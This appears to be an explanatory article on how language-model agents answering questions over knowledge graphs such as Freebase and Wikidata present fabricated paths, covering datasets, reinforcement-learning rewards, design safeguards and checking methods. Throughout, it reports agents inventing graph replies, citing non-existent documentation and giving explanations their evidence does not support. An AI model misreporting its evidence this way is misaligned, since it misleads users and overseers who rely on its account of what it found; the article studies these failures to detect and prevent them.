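# Fabricated paths in knowledge-graph question answering by language-model agents

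## Knowledge graphs, question-answering agents and fabricated paths

A knowledge graph is a set of facts stored as triples, each linking two entities by a named relation, as in (Chicago, located_in_state, Illinois). A question-answering agent is a language model that answers questions by sending queries to such a graph and reading the replies. This arrangement is appealing because a person can look up every step behind an answer. But the model can also write steps that read like facts from the graph but are not in it. A fabricated path is a chain of facts that the model presents as the graph's content when the graph lacks at least one entity, relation or triple in the chain.

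### Triples, relations and paths

The first entity of a triple is its head and the second is its tail. A graph of five triples is enough to show most of what can go wrong:

- (Chicago, located_in_state, Illinois)
- (Springfield, located_in_state, Illinois)
- (Illinois, has_capital, Springfield)
- (Illinois, located_in_country, United States)
- (Chicago, located_in_county, Cook County)

Answering "What is the capital of the state in which Chicago lies?" requires two triples, one linking Chicago to Illinois and one linking Illinois to Springfield, so this is a two-hop question. Questions that require two or more triples are called multi-hop.

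A path is a chain of triples in which each begins at the entity where the last ended. With $\mathcal{G}$ for the set of triples in the graph, a path of $k$ steps is a list of triples $t_1, \dots, t_k$ that meets two conditions:

$$\operatorname{tail}(t_i) = \operatorname{head}(t_{i+1}) \text{ for every } i < k, \qquad t_i \in \mathcal{G} \text{ for every } i.$$

*Graph-constrained Reasoning* (2024) and *ProgRAG* (Park, Yang and colleagues, 2025) both give this definition. If the condition on the right fails for a single $i$, the chain is not a path in the graph, but it still reads like one, and a reader without access to the graph cannot tell.

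*Reasoning on Graphs* (2023) distinguishes a path from a relation path, which is a sequence of relations with no entities filled in. The relation path "located_in_state, then has_capital" works as a plan for answering the question. "located_in_county, then has_capital" also uses relations that exist in the graph, but from Chicago it leads to Cook County, which has no has_capital relation. So a sensible plan made of real relations can still match no path in the graph.

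A triple also has only one direction. A query may follow it backwards, from tail to head, but (Springfield, has_capital, Illinois) is still not in the graph above. The direction is easy to get wrong. *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which presents an agent called KG-R1, uses nearly the same Chicago question as its example. In its text, the relation capital_of runs from Springfield to Illinois, but in its sample path a few lines later the relation runs from Illinois to Springfield, so one of the two, taken literally, is an invented triple.

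### Freebase, Wikidata and the two question sets

Most studies use one of two public graphs, Freebase or Wikidata. Freebase opened in 2007 as a community-edited database. Google later acquired it and shut it down in May 2016, so researchers work with old copies of the data. Freebase relation names have three parts separated by dots, which Park and colleagues explain as a domain, a source type and a target type. In (Lou Seal, sports.mascot.team, San Francisco Giants), for example, the relation belongs to sports and leads from a mascot to a team. Freebase entities have identifiers such as m.09c7w0, which can't be understood without looking them up. Wikidata, which volunteers have edited since 2012, uses codes for both entities and relations. For example, the relation P31 means "instance of".

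Agents may guess what opaque relation codes mean. In one KG-R1 sample run on Wikidata, the agent looks up what the name Solberg is linked to by P282, Wikidata's code for "writing system", and the graph returns "Latin script". The model then writes that, according to "the API documentation", P282 corresponds to type.object.name, a Freebase-style name. The agent's instructions describe four query functions but contain no such documentation.

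Studies that use Freebase use versions of very different sizes. In *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs*, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2024) used a version with about 88 million entities, 20,000 relations and 126 million triples. The KG-R1 experiments used one with 4.9 million entities and 663 relations, and the server searched only a small cached part of it for each question. A triple can therefore be missing from one study's Freebase and present in another's, so whether a path is fabricated should be judged against the copy the agent could query.

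The two question sets used most in this research are both built on Freebase. Yih and colleagues released WebQSP with *The Value of Semantic Parse Labeling for Knowledge Base Question Answering* (2016). Its 4,737 questions come from an earlier collection drawn from Google's search suggestions. Annotators gave each question a query in SPARQL, a formal language for querying graphs. Most of the questions take one or two hops to answer.

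Talmor and Berant introduced ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ), the harder set, in *The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions* (2018). *A Survey on Complex Question Answering over Knowledge Base* (2020) gives its size as 34,689 questions. According to *Repartitioning of the ComplexWebQuestions Dataset* (2018), they sampled WebQSP questions, extended the SPARQL queries by rule, generated stilted questions from the longer queries, and had crowd workers rephrase the questions. One result is "Which school that Sir Ernest Rutherford attended has the latest founding date?" The official answer to a CWQ question is whatever Freebase returned for the query, even if it was wrong.

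*Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a manual check of samples from WebQSP and CWQ. Zhang and colleagues judged 52% of 100 WebQSP items and 49.33% of 300 CWQ items correct. With only 100 items, the WebQSP figure could be off by about ten points either way. WebQSP's official answer to where Andy Murray started playing tennis is 2005. Its answer to who is president of Peru "now" is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016. Zhang and colleagues count around 30 papers from 2023 to 2025 that evaluated systems on one or both sets.

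### One run of an agent

The KG-R1 server accepts four kinds of query. `get_tail_relations` returns the relations that lead out of an entity, and `get_head_relations` returns the relations that lead into it. `get_tail_entities` takes a head and a relation and returns the tails, while `get_head_entities` takes a tail and a relation and returns the heads.

On the Chicago question, the software gives the model the question, a starting entity (Chicago) and a description of the four queries. The model begins by reasoning that it must first find the state. It then writes `get_tail_relations("Chicago")` between two markers that separate a query from other text. The software runs the query on the graph and appends the reply (located_in_state, located_in_county) between another pair of markers, which completes one turn.

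In the next turn the model reads the reply, chooses the first relation and calls `get_tail_entities("Chicago", "located_in_state")`, which returns Illinois. Its third query, for the relations that leave Illinois, returns `has_capital` and `located_in_country`. The fourth follows `has_capital` and returns Springfield. The model then writes "Springfield" between the final-answer markers, and the run ends. The trajectory is the full record of the attempt, with the model's text, its queries and the graph's replies.

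The reasoning, queries and replies form one continuous text. The model writes most of it, and only the replies come from the graph. Two of the four queries only looked up the relations' names. A model can skip both by guessing the names, which carries little risk on a graph of five triples but is risky on one with thousands of dotted names.

### How training scores a run

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Here the policy is the language model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many questions, the attempts are scored, and the policy is adjusted to make text from high-scoring attempts more likely.

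Scores come in two forms. An outcome reward depends on the final answer, for instance 1 for Springfield and 0 for anything else. When a question has several correct answers, *KBQA-R1* (2026), which trains another agent on Freebase, measures the overlap between the agent's answers and the official ones. A step reward, or process reward, scores a single turn or the reasoning steps, for example by giving a small bonus for each query that gets a non-empty reply.

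The raw score alone is a poor guide because nearly every attempt at an easy question scores well. Training therefore uses the advantage, which is how much better an attempt or a turn scored than some baseline. It makes text with a positive advantage more likely and text with a negative advantage less likely. The two common training methods differ in how they set the baseline.

PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) computes the advantage using a second model, the critic, which predicts from the text so far how much reward is still to come. The advantage is the amount by which the actual result exceeds that prediction. Because the critic learns to make these predictions during training, they can be wrong, which makes the advantage wrong too.

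GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) has no critic. The model makes $n$ attempts at the same question, and their average reward $R$ is the baseline. In the form that *KBQA-R1* uses, attempt $i$ has the advantage

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} R_j.$$

Suppose four attempts at the Chicago question give the answers Springfield, Springfield, United States and Cook County, with a reward only for the outcome. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.5. The two attempts that answered Springfield get an advantage of +0.5 and the other two get −0.5. KG-R1 also divides by the spread of the group's scores and calculates a separate advantage for each turn. Both methods limit the size of each update to keep the policy from changing too much at once.

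### Kinds of fabrication

An agent can give the right answer to the Chicago question, Springfield, and invent something on the way in at least four different manners.

| Kind | What the model writes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Absent entity | Chicago → located_in_state → North Illinois → has_capital → Springfield | The entity North Illinois |
| Absent relation | Chicago → governed_from → Springfield | The relation governed_from |
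| Absent triple | Chicago → located_in_state → Illinois → located_in_country → United States → has_capital → Springfield | The triple (United States, has_capital, Springfield) |
| Fabricated observation | "Tail entities for Illinois, has_capital: Springfield", in the form of a reply, with no query sent | The reply itself |

The absent triple is the hardest path error to catch by eye. United States, has_capital and Springfield are all in the graph, so checking the names one by one won't reveal the error, and a reader has to check the whole triple.

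A fabricated observation is a different kind of error because the model writes text that should come from the graph. The content of the one in the table happens to be correct, because the graph does contain (Illinois, has_capital, Springfield) and would have returned it. But the graph never returned that reply, and anyone who later reads the trajectory will take the line for evidence. The content can also be nonsense. In one PPO training run from the KG-R1 experiments, the model wrote its own reply to a query about the director of the film *Inception* and included Barack Obama in the list.

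A model fabricates when it presents a guess as something the graph contains. If the agent queries `get_tail_entities("Chicago", "governed_from")`, the KG-R1 server returns an error because the relation does not exist. The server has separate messages for an unknown entity and for a query that finds no triple, so its errors correspond to the first three rows of the table. An agent that reads the error and tries another relation has only made a bad guess. *KBQA-R1* uses the term "schema hallucination" for queries that look executable but name invalid or irrelevant relations, which includes bad guesses. If the model writes a path straight into its reasoning or answer, the server never receives it and returns no error.

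### What fabrication is often confused with

A spurious path exists in the graph and reaches the right answer, but does not justify it. On the small graph, an agent can go from Chicago to Illinois and then follow located_in_state backwards, which returns the cities Chicago and Springfield. It discards Chicago and answers Springfield. Both triples are real and the answer is correct, but the path shows only that Springfield is a city in Illinois. If the graph also listed Peoria as a city in Illinois, this method would no longer single out Springfield.

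A spurious path can be hard to tell from a valid one. As their example of a valid path, Nguyen and colleagues answer "Who is the brother of Justin Bieber?" by going from Justin Bieber to his father Jeremy, then following father_of to Jaxon Bieber. But father_of leads to all of Jeremy's children, including his daughters. The path supports "sibling" or "half-sibling", but "brother" also requires the fact that Jaxon is male, which the path doesn't include.

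An unretrieved triple is one that is in the graph but that no query in the run returned. Suppose the agent looks up Chicago's state, receives Illinois, and then answers Springfield with the full two-step path, without ever querying has_capital. The whole path is in the graph, but the agent supplied the second step from what the model had learned in earlier training, and it would have written the same line if the graph had lacked that triple. A KG-R1 sample run on the names of Victoria Beckham's children has a small case of this kind. The graph returns four children for her. The agent then asks for the parents of one of them, Brooklyn, gets David and Victoria, and writes that all four "confirm" to have David and Victoria as parents. For the other three, no reply had mentioned David. Only checking the graph, not the trajectory, can show whether those three triples are unretrieved or absent.

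The same ambiguity affects one of the few measurements in this area. *KG-TRACES* (2025) trains a model to tag each claim in its reasoning as coming from the graph or as its own inference. On 300 questions from WebQSP and CWQ, a language-model judge found that the paths given to the model supported 81.0% of the claims tagged as coming from the graph. The judge found no support in those paths for the other 19%, but some of these claims may still be in the graph, so 19% is not a rate of fabricated paths.

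The graph can also lack true facts. Cook County is in Illinois, but (Cook County, located_in_state, Illinois) is not among the five triples. *StressEval* (2026), which builds test questions from cases where models fail, sorts such gaps into missing entities, missing attributes and missing links between facts. In one of its examples, a graph records that a person works at a company but not their job title. An agent that fills a gap from memory and says so has not fabricated anything. If it attributes the whole chain Chicago → Cook County → Illinois → Springfield to the graph, the path is fabricated even though every statement in it is true, because the link from Cook County to Illinois did not come from the graph.

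Some systems are designed to let the language model fill gaps in the paths from the graph. *Paths-over-Graph* (2024) reports that for up to 14% of its answers, depending on the question set, those paths were insufficient and the model completed the reasoning from its own knowledge. This is harmless as long as the user can see which parts came from the graph and which came from the model.

A path's presence in the graph can also be mistaken for proof that it is true. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* uses the term "zero hallucination" when the graph contains every step of a path, and says this ensures agreement with real-world facts. But it ensures agreement only with the graph, and a Freebase path to Peru's current president can exist in the graph and still be years out of date.

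Finally, an agent can reach a wrong answer through real triples. Chicago → located_in_state → Illinois → located_in_country → United States is a real path, but "United States" is the wrong answer to a question that asks for a capital. Park and colleagues call a failure a retrieval error if the retrieved evidence did not contain the answer, and a reasoning error if it did. Neither category shows whether the agent fabricated anything, since a model that finds no evidence may report that or invent some.

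### Why a correct answer does not show that its path is real

A check of the final answer covers only the last entity, which is Springfield in every row of the table of fabrications. If one of the two successful attempts in the GRPO example had gone through North Illinois, it would still have had a reward of 1 and an advantage of +0.5, the same as the attempt that followed the real path, because the formula has no term for the path. Whether training on such rewards makes models fabricate more is a separate, empirical question.

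Models can often answer without the graph. In the KG-R1 experiments, models with no access to it answered between 17% and 28% of WebQSP questions correctly. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o, also without the graph, scored 90.39% on FreeBaseQA, a set of simpler questions. When a model can already answer a question, it may not have used the path it writes to reach the answer.

Nguyen and colleagues compared the accuracy of models' answers with the accuracy of their reasoning paths. They gave six models from the 2023–24 period questions from CWQ and from GrailQA, another Freebase set, and asked for step-by-step reasoning in a fixed format. Their software matched each step to the most similar triple in Freebase, rejected the step if the similarity was too low, and then tested whether the triples connected the question to the answer. Answers scored higher than reasoning for every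 model, by an average of 15.76 points on CWQ and 16.44 on GrailQA. On GrailQA, ChatGPT scored 23.69 for answers and 4.17 for reasoning. Most of the faulty reasoning contained factual errors. Two people checked 100 of the software's verdicts on ChatGPT's CWQ reasoning, and the software agreed with them well (F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of about 89 and 91).

They also conclude that the gap grows with the size of the model. Their GrailQA figures mostly fit that, but their CWQ figures don't. On CWQ, the gap is 11.27 points for the smallest Mistral model, 28.58 for Vicuna, which is between the other two in size, and 12.72 for ChatGPT.

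These numbers are evidence that a correct answer does not guarantee a sound path, but they are not rates of fabricated paths. The models had no graph to query and did not claim to quote one, and a true step counted against them if Freebase lacked it. The gap is also a difference between two overall scores, so it does not give the share of correct answers that came with bad reasoning.

An answer that the benchmark marks wrong doesn't prove that the agent fabricated a path either. An agent may follow a real path to the place where Andy Murray first played tennis, but WebQSP will mark it wrong because the official answer is 2005. Exact matching causes a smaller version of the same problem. A model asked what the Australian dollar is called fails if it answers "Australian dollar", because the official answer is "AUD".

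## Where an invented path can enter an agent, and how its design can block it

An invented path can enter a run at four places: the plan the model writes before its first query, the arguments of a query, the graph's reply, and the explanation that goes with the answer. Plans and arguments are easier to check because they have to run on the graph before they yield anything. A made-up reply or explanation goes straight into the transcript unless the agent's design blocks it.

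### A plan written before the first query

When an agent plans first, the model has the question and its training, but it has not yet seen which relations surround the starting entity. The plan is therefore a guess about how the graph's editors stored the facts. For the Chicago question, a model might write "located_in_county, then has_capital". The small graph has no such path, even though counties do have seats of government and plenty of text mentions them.

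*Reasoning on Graphs* presents RoG, a method in which the model plans using only relations. A retrieval step then looks for chains of real triples that match the plan, and the model answers from those. With the plan "located_in_state, then has_capital", the retrieval step finds Chicago → Illinois → Springfield. With the county plan, it finds nothing, and because that plan names no entities, a reader can't mistake it for a fact about Chicago. However, one wrong relation spoils a whole plan, and if no other plan succeeds, the model has to answer without evidence.

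*BYOKG-RAG* (Mavromatis, Adeshina and colleagues, 2025) shows the model the graph's schema, which lists its entity types and relations, and asks it to draft the question's entities, some relation paths, a database query and a provisional answer. One tool tries to follow the drafted relation paths from the starting entities and keeps only those it can follow in the graph. Seeing the schema should make the model less likely to invent relation names, though a schema with thousands of relations makes the prompt very long.

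Another of their tools is riskier because it searches for the shortest path between the question's entities and the provisional answer, which may have come from the model's memory. If the provisional answer is "United States", the tool returns Chicago → Illinois → United States. Both triples are real, but the tool found them by looking for support for a guess.

*KnowPath* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has the model write far more before it explores the graph. The model first lists triples about the question's main entities, then joins them into a complete path to an answer, for example Chicago → part_of → Illinois → seat_of_government → Springfield. Neither relation is in the small graph. The agent then explores the real graph for up to three rounds, using this path as a hint about which relations and entities to follow. If it still has no answer after the last round, it answers from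 the path it wrote itself. Unless the software labels that path, a user can't tell it from one that came from Freebase.

The self-written paths make the system more accurate. With DeepSeek-V3, the full system answered 73.5% of CWQ questions correctly, compared with 67.3% without the self-written paths, 64.7% with those paths but no exploration of the graph, and 39.2% for the model alone. The rise from 39.2% to 64.7% is surprisingly large for a change of prompt. In the same paper, ordinary step-by-step prompting raised the CWQ score only from 37.6% to 38.8%, though possibly with a different model. If the result holds up, designers have a good reason to keep such paths. It also means that a version with no graph at all gets within nine points of the full system, so accuracy is weak evidence that the paths are real.

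### The arguments of a query

Relation names follow patterns, which language models are very good at continuing. Freebase contains people.person.children and people.person.parents, and a model that has seen both can just as easily produce people.person.wife, whether or not the graph has it. On the small graph, a model that has seen has_capital may produce has_governor, which does not exist. The relation located_in_country does exist, but only Illinois has it, and a model can easily use it on Chicago too.

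*KBQA-R1* reports that before any training on the task, most of a model's trajectories contain malformed actions, hallucinated relations or invalid query structures. It counts these errors together, so we can't tell from this result how often the model invents relations.

The simplest block is the query executor, the software that runs queries on the graph. It returns an error for a bad guess, as the KG-R1 server does, so the guess brings back no invented fact. The failed query wastes a turn, though, and after a bare error message the model may guess again.

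Rejection is more useful when queries are small. When a system writes a complete formal query at once, a misspelt relation or a misplaced bracket can make the whole query fail. In *KBQA-R1* the model builds the query one operation at a time, so an error can be traced to a particular step.

Some systems repair a bad relation name so that the agent doesn't lose a turn. *Case-Based Reasoning for Natural Language Queries over Knowledge Bases* (Das, Zaheer and colleagues, 2021) describes an early example, CBR-KBQA, which finds training questions similar to a new question. A model then writes a query by reusing parts of their queries, but the borrowed relations may not fit. If the similar questions were about real people and the new one is about a fictional character, the model may use the "siblings" relation for people, while the graph stores the character's siblings under a separate relation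 for fictional characters.

A final step therefore compares each relation in the query with those the entity has, and replaces any that the entity lacks with the most similar one it has. The software measures similarity either between the relations' names or between numerical representations of the relations learned from the graph's structure.

The repair helped slightly when Das and colleagues added it to T5-11B, a large language model they had fine-tuned to write queries. The share of questions with exactly the right set of answers rose from 56.5% to 57.7% on WebQSP and from 52.4% to 55.6% on CWQ. The repair swaps single relations, so it can't change the query's structure. If the model writes (Chicago, capital_of_its_state, ?), swapping the relation can't fix the query, because the graph connects Chicago to the answer through two relations.

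Repairing a query can also hide an invented relation. Suppose the model writes a query for Chicago using governed_from, which isn't in the graph, and the software substitutes the nearest real relation, located_in_state, and returns Illinois. If the transcript keeps the model's wording, it shows a real result for an invented relation, and a reader will conclude that the graph records Chicago as governed from Illinois. The software should log the relation it ran as well as the one the model wrote.

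*KBQA-R1* combines repair with rejection. Its software scores the proposed relation against every relation at the current entity and compares the best score with two thresholds. If the score is above the higher threshold, the software runs the best match. If it is between the two, the software still runs the best match but adds the closest candidates to the reply, so that the model can see the match was uncertain. If it is below the lower threshold, the software rejects the action and returns a list of neighbouring relations. The thresholds determine how often the software silently changes the model's meaning.

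In a stricter design, the model only picks from lists that the software fetches, so it never has to supply a name itself. The software fetches all the relations at the current entity, and the model picks from them. The software then fetches the entities that the chosen relations lead to, and the model picks again. KnowPath explores the graph this way, and BYOKG-RAG offers this method as one of its tools.

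If a model is only shown a list in its prompt, it can still write something that isn't on it. BYOKG-RAG handles this by keeping only those triples from its own fetched list whose relation the model selected, so an invented relation name matches nothing.

Choosing from lists takes many model calls. Zhao and colleagues found that Think-on-Graph, an earlier agent of this kind, averages 22.6 calls and about 9,700 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) per CWQ question, while KnowPath averages 9.9 calls and about 2,700 tokens. Zhao and colleagues don't isolate the cause, but the self-written path probably helps because it directs the agent's search. Choosing from lists also limits the model to looking one step ahead. From Chicago, the state and the county look equally promising, and only the next list shows that the county leads nowhere.

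### The graph's reply

In a transcript, a reply follows every query. A model that has seen transcripts, whether in its instructions or in training that did not mask the replies, has learned to predict a reply after a query. Next-token prediction does not distinguish the text the model should write from the text the server should write. If generation continues past the end of `get_tail_entities("Illinois", "has_capital")`, the likeliest continuation is a reply marker and the name of a city. The name will probably be right for Illinois, but for an obscure district the model will produce an equally fluent reply that may well be wrong. Invented replies about well-known subjects can also be wrong, as one about a famous film in KG-R1's PPO run shows.

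The program that runs the model can block an invented reply by stopping generation as soon as the marker that closes a query appears in the new text. It then discards anything after the marker, runs the query and appends the server's reply. The model continues only once the real reply is part of its input. Checking for the marker as text is safer than checking for it as tokens, because a model can split the same marker into tokens in more than one way.

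Halting on that marker alone is not enough, because a model can open a reply without having sent a query, and then the marker never appears. The program should therefore also prevent the model from writing the marker that opens a reply. With both rules in place, only the server can write a block marked as a reply. This follows from the mechanism and needs no experiment to confirm. But a model can still write in its reasoning that "the graph shows the capital is Springfield", which requires no marker, and a reader may believe it.

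The other drawback is delay, since the model has to wait for the server at every query. Designers can make it wait less often by allowing several queries in one turn, as *KBQA-R1* does. But then the model may write later queries before it has received the earlier replies. It could request Chicago's state and the capital of Illinois in the same turn, before any reply has mentioned Illinois. Both replies would be genuine, but the link between them would come from the model's memory.

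### The explanation written at the end

An agent can query the graph correctly, receive real replies and still report an invented path. Its explanation is ordinary text, which the system can output without checking it against the graph. The model may also have read a more familiar account many times in training. After following Chicago → Illinois → Springfield, it might say it found a longer route through Cook County in the graph, even though the graph does not link Cook County to Illinois.

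*Graph-constrained Reasoning* gives an example in which a model's explanation can't have produced its answer. When asked where the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from, a model with no restriction on its text writes a path from Russell through people.person.place_of_birth to Tampa, then gives the correct answer, "Mobile, Alabama".

One way to block this is to have software, instead of the model, assemble the explanation from the logged replies. The result is harder to read, and something still has to choose which retrieved triples matter.

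*Graph-constrained Reasoning* lets the model write the path but restricts which tokens it can use. Before the model starts, software collects every path of up to two triples that begins at an entity in the question. From Chicago there are four:

- Chicago → located_in_state → Illinois
- Chicago → located_in_county → Cook County
- Chicago → located_in_state → Illinois → has_capital → Springfield
- Chicago → located_in_state → Illinois → located_in_country → United States

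The software splits these paths into tokens and stores them in a prefix tree, or trie, in which paths that begin alike share a branch:

```
Chicago → located_in_
├── state → Illinois  [may end]
│   ├── → has_capital → Springfield  [may end]
│   └── → located_in_country → United States  [may end]
└── county → Cook County  [may end]
```

A special marker switches the restriction on. Suppose the model has written "Chicago → located_in_" and gives "country" a probability of 0.5, "state" 0.4 and "county" 0.1. Left alone, it would most likely write "country", and so begin a triple that the graph lacks. The tree has no such branch at that point, so the software multiplies the 0.5 by zero, and "state" becomes the best remaining choice. For a path made of tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$ and a question $q$, the rule is

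$$P(w \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_\phi(w_i \mid q, w_{1:i-1})\; C(w_i \mid w_{1:i-1}),$$

where $P_\phi$ is the model's own probability for the next token. $C$ is 1 if the text so far, including $w_i$, is the beginning of at least one stored path, and 0 otherwise. A single zero makes the whole product zero, so the model can't write a path with an invented entity, relation or triple.

The rule checks one token at a time, so the model can get stuck. A model generating the Cook County explanation above can write Chicago → located_in_county → Cook County, because that path is real. But the branch ends there, so the path cannot reach the capital. The system reduces this risk by developing the ten most probable paths in parallel.

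When a path is complete, the restriction switches off and the model writes a provisional answer. A second, general-purpose model such as ChatGPT then reads the ten paths with their provisional answers and writes the final answer, also without restriction. The guarantee covers only the text between the path markers, so the second model could still invent a path when explaining its answer, even if all ten paths it read are real.

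Building the tree took about 0.28 seconds per question and half a megabyte for two-hop paths. The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, but even four-hop trees took only 7.5 megabytes. Accuracy was the main reason to stop at two hops. It fell at three and four, apparently because the extra paths added noise. But a two-hop tree contains no complete path for a question that needs three. On CWQ, the system's F1 score was 62.44 for two-hop questions and 43.82 for longer ones. RoG's score fell by a similar amount, so the longer questions are also harder in themselves.

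The restriction also doesn't help the model pick a relevant path. When a Llama-3.1-8B that had not been fine-tuned wrote the paths and ChatGPT wrote the final answers, the system found a correct answer to 28.25% of WebQSP questions, compared with 59.3% for ChatGPT without a graph. Every path was real, so it seems that badly chosen paths hurt ChatGPT's answers more than having no paths. Fine-tuning Llama on paths that connect questions to their answers raised the system's result to 92.74%.

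Turning off the restriction barely changed the fine-tuned system's accuracy on CWQ, but fewer than half of its correct answers then came with a path that existed in the graph.

### Agents that can only move along edges

*RANGER* (Mikhaylov, Konoplev and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem during the search by using a small neural network instead of a language model to move through the graph. At each step, the software lists the edges that touch the current entity, in both directions, and the network gives each option a probability. From Illinois, it could follow has_capital to Springfield, located_in_country to the United States, or located_in_state backwards to Chicago or Springfield. It could also end the search. The network produces no text, so it cannot propose governed_from.

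Even so, a few of the available moves are not stored facts. RANGER adds "virtual edges" that jump to entities with a similar meaning, so that the network can cross between disconnected parts of a graph. On the small graph, such a jump might lead from Chicago straight to Springfield, since both are cities in Illinois. The network would reach the right answer without using a single triple. If the software then printed the jump as a stored relation, the user would see a fabricated path, even though the agent can't write text. RANGER marks the jumps internally as a separate type of move, and a designer who copies the idea should keep that mark in anything a user sees.

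RANGER still uses language models before and after its network runs. One splits the question into simpler searches, and another writes the answer from the triples the network collected. The second model can misreport its evidence, as ChatGPT can in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*. Software built the graphs in these experiments by extracting facts from text, so the presence of an edge shows only that the software produced it.

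The network needed ten million training steps on the graph it would search. On 150 questions from HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions based on Wikipedia, it scored 0.697 with a language-model judge, against 0.673 for a hand-written search method. That difference is about four questions and could be chance. Pooling the triples from both methods raised the score to 0.810, so the network seems to find useful triples that the hand-written search misses.

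### Real paths that do not justify the answer

All these blocks guarantee at most that a path exists, and the path can still be irrelevant to the question. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* was asked which electorate the Australian politician Anna Bligh represents. It followed real triples from Bligh to a government position she held, and then to that position's jurisdiction, Queensland. The right answer was the electoral district of South Brisbane.

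A path can also be spurious, meaning that it reaches the right answer without justifying it. Mikhaylov and colleagues give the example of the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, whose academic advisor was G. H. Hardy. A path leads from Ramanujan to the Hardy–Ramanujan asymptotic formula, for which he is known, and then to Hardy, who studied it, but neither link shows that Hardy was Ramanujan's advisor.

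*Graph-constrained Reasoning* presents a spurious path as a success. Asked for the wife of the historian Niall Ferguson, the system goes from Ferguson to his son Thomas and from Thomas to his parent Ayaan Hirsi Ali. The answer is correct, but the path does not establish it, because two people can have a child together without being married.

The system's training may encourage such paths. For each training question, the researchers took all the shortest paths between the question's entities and its answers, which gave 28,307 examples from 2,826 WebQSP questions, or about ten per question. Some of these examples exist because a question has several answers, but a path can be short without justifying the answer.

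*Path Spuriousness-aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Hop Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to measure the problem. Its agents fill in a missing triple, such as (Tom, educatedAt, ?), by walking along edges. They can't invent an edge, so the results show what can still go wrong when fabrication is impossible.

Their idea is that a good line of reasoning should keep working when the entities in the middle change. They fix the starting entity and the sequence of relations, and find every path in the graph that fits. Each of these is a substitution, and the original path counts as one of them. Path spuriousness is the share of substitutions that end at a wrong answer:

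$$PS = 1 - \frac{\text{substitutions that end at a correct answer}}{\text{all substitutions}}.$$

In their example, Tom was educated at both MIT and a high school, and three paths lead from him to MIT. One goes through his teacher Mary, who works at MIT. His only other teacher works at the high school, so both substitutions end at a correct answer and the score is 1 − 2/2 = 0. Another path goes through Jerry, who was born in the same country as Tom and once visited MIT. The same relations also lead through Jerry to CMU, which he visited too, and through Bob, another person born there, to UC Berkeley. Tom attended neither, so the score is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. The last path goes through a friend who was educated at MIT. Tom has one other friend, who was educated at Stanford, and the score is 1/2. (The paper swaps the labels of the first two paths when it gives these values, but the counts make clear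 which is which.)

The same count works on the Chicago question if the official answer replaces the missing triple. The path from Chicago to Illinois and then along has_capital leads only to Springfield, so it scores 0. The path to Illinois and then backwards along located_in_state leads to Chicago and Springfield, so it scores 1/2. Adding Peoria raises that score to 2/3. The Ferguson path would also do badly. If the graph lists two parents for each child, at least half of the substitutions end at Ferguson himself.

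Jiang and colleagues averaged this score over the paths that led agents to correct answers on five graphs. The table compares MultiHop, an earlier agent, with their own, which receives a lower reward in training for spurious paths. "First answer correct" is the share of test cases in which the agent ranked the correct answer first.

| Graph | MultiHop: mean spuriousness | MultiHop: first answer correct | Jiang and colleagues: mean spuriousness | Jiang and colleagues: first answer correct |
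|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMLS (medical terms) | 34.7% | 90.5% | 12.7% | 89.1% |
| Kinship (family relations) | 51.6% | 78.8% | 25.6% | 76.2% |
| FB15K-237 (part of Freebase) | 49.4% | 32.7% | 35.9% | 30.9% |
| WN18RR (relations between words) | 26.1% | 41.2% | 18.1% | 42.1% |
| NELL-995 (facts from the web) | 20.9% | 65.0% | 18.5% | 65.7% |

On the Freebase graph, about half of the substitutions for an average MultiHop path led to a wrong answer. The new reward lowered spuriousness on all five graphs but reduced accuracy by between one and three points on three of them. On the graph of word relations, spuriousness rose with the maximum path length for all three agents tested.

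AMIE+, a program that mines logical rules from a graph and is supposed to reason soundly, served as a check on the metric. It had the lowest spuriousness on every graph. This supports the metric less than it appears to, because AMIE+ selects rules whose predictions mostly hold in the graph, and the metric counts nearly the same thing.

The metric also depends on how complete the graph is. If Tom's second friend had studied at MIT too but the graph lacked that fact, the path through friends would look worse than it is. A sparse graph can also make a bad path look good. Suppose the small graph also contained (Chicago, has_rail_link_to, Springfield) and no other rail links. That path has only one substitution and it ends at the right answer, so it scores a perfect 0, although a railway line has nothing to do with which city is the capital. Jiang and colleagues suspect that sparsity explains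 why most agents scored about the same on NELL-995, where an entity has fewer than two edges on average. On dense graphs, the metric can be slow to compute, because the software must find every substitution and the search grows exponentially with the length of the path.

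## Checking an agent's path against the graph

Most agents let the model write its reasoning and explanations freely, so the paths in them need to be checked afterwards to see whether they are real. Most of these checks are simple lookups that a program can run on thousands of trajectories. The program needs access to the graph the agent used and a trustworthy record of what the graph returned.

### The server's log

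That record should come from the server. For each query, the server logs the run, the turn, the query it executed, the reply it sent and the version of the graph. If the software changed a relation name before running the query, the log should include both names.

A reply often contains only part of a triple. For example, `get_tail_entities("Illinois", "has_capital")` returns only "Springfield", so the logger has to combine the query with the reply to record (Illinois, has_capital, Springfield).

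The model may also receive much less than the database returns. *GraphWalker* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that queries all of Freebase. Its software fetches up to 100 relations in each direction and ranks them. In the main experiments, it passes only the top 20 to the model. In the training runs that Xu and colleagues generated, the model also received at most five triples per relation. If a person has eight children in the graph, someone reading a log of the raw database results could wrongly conclude that the model had received all eight.

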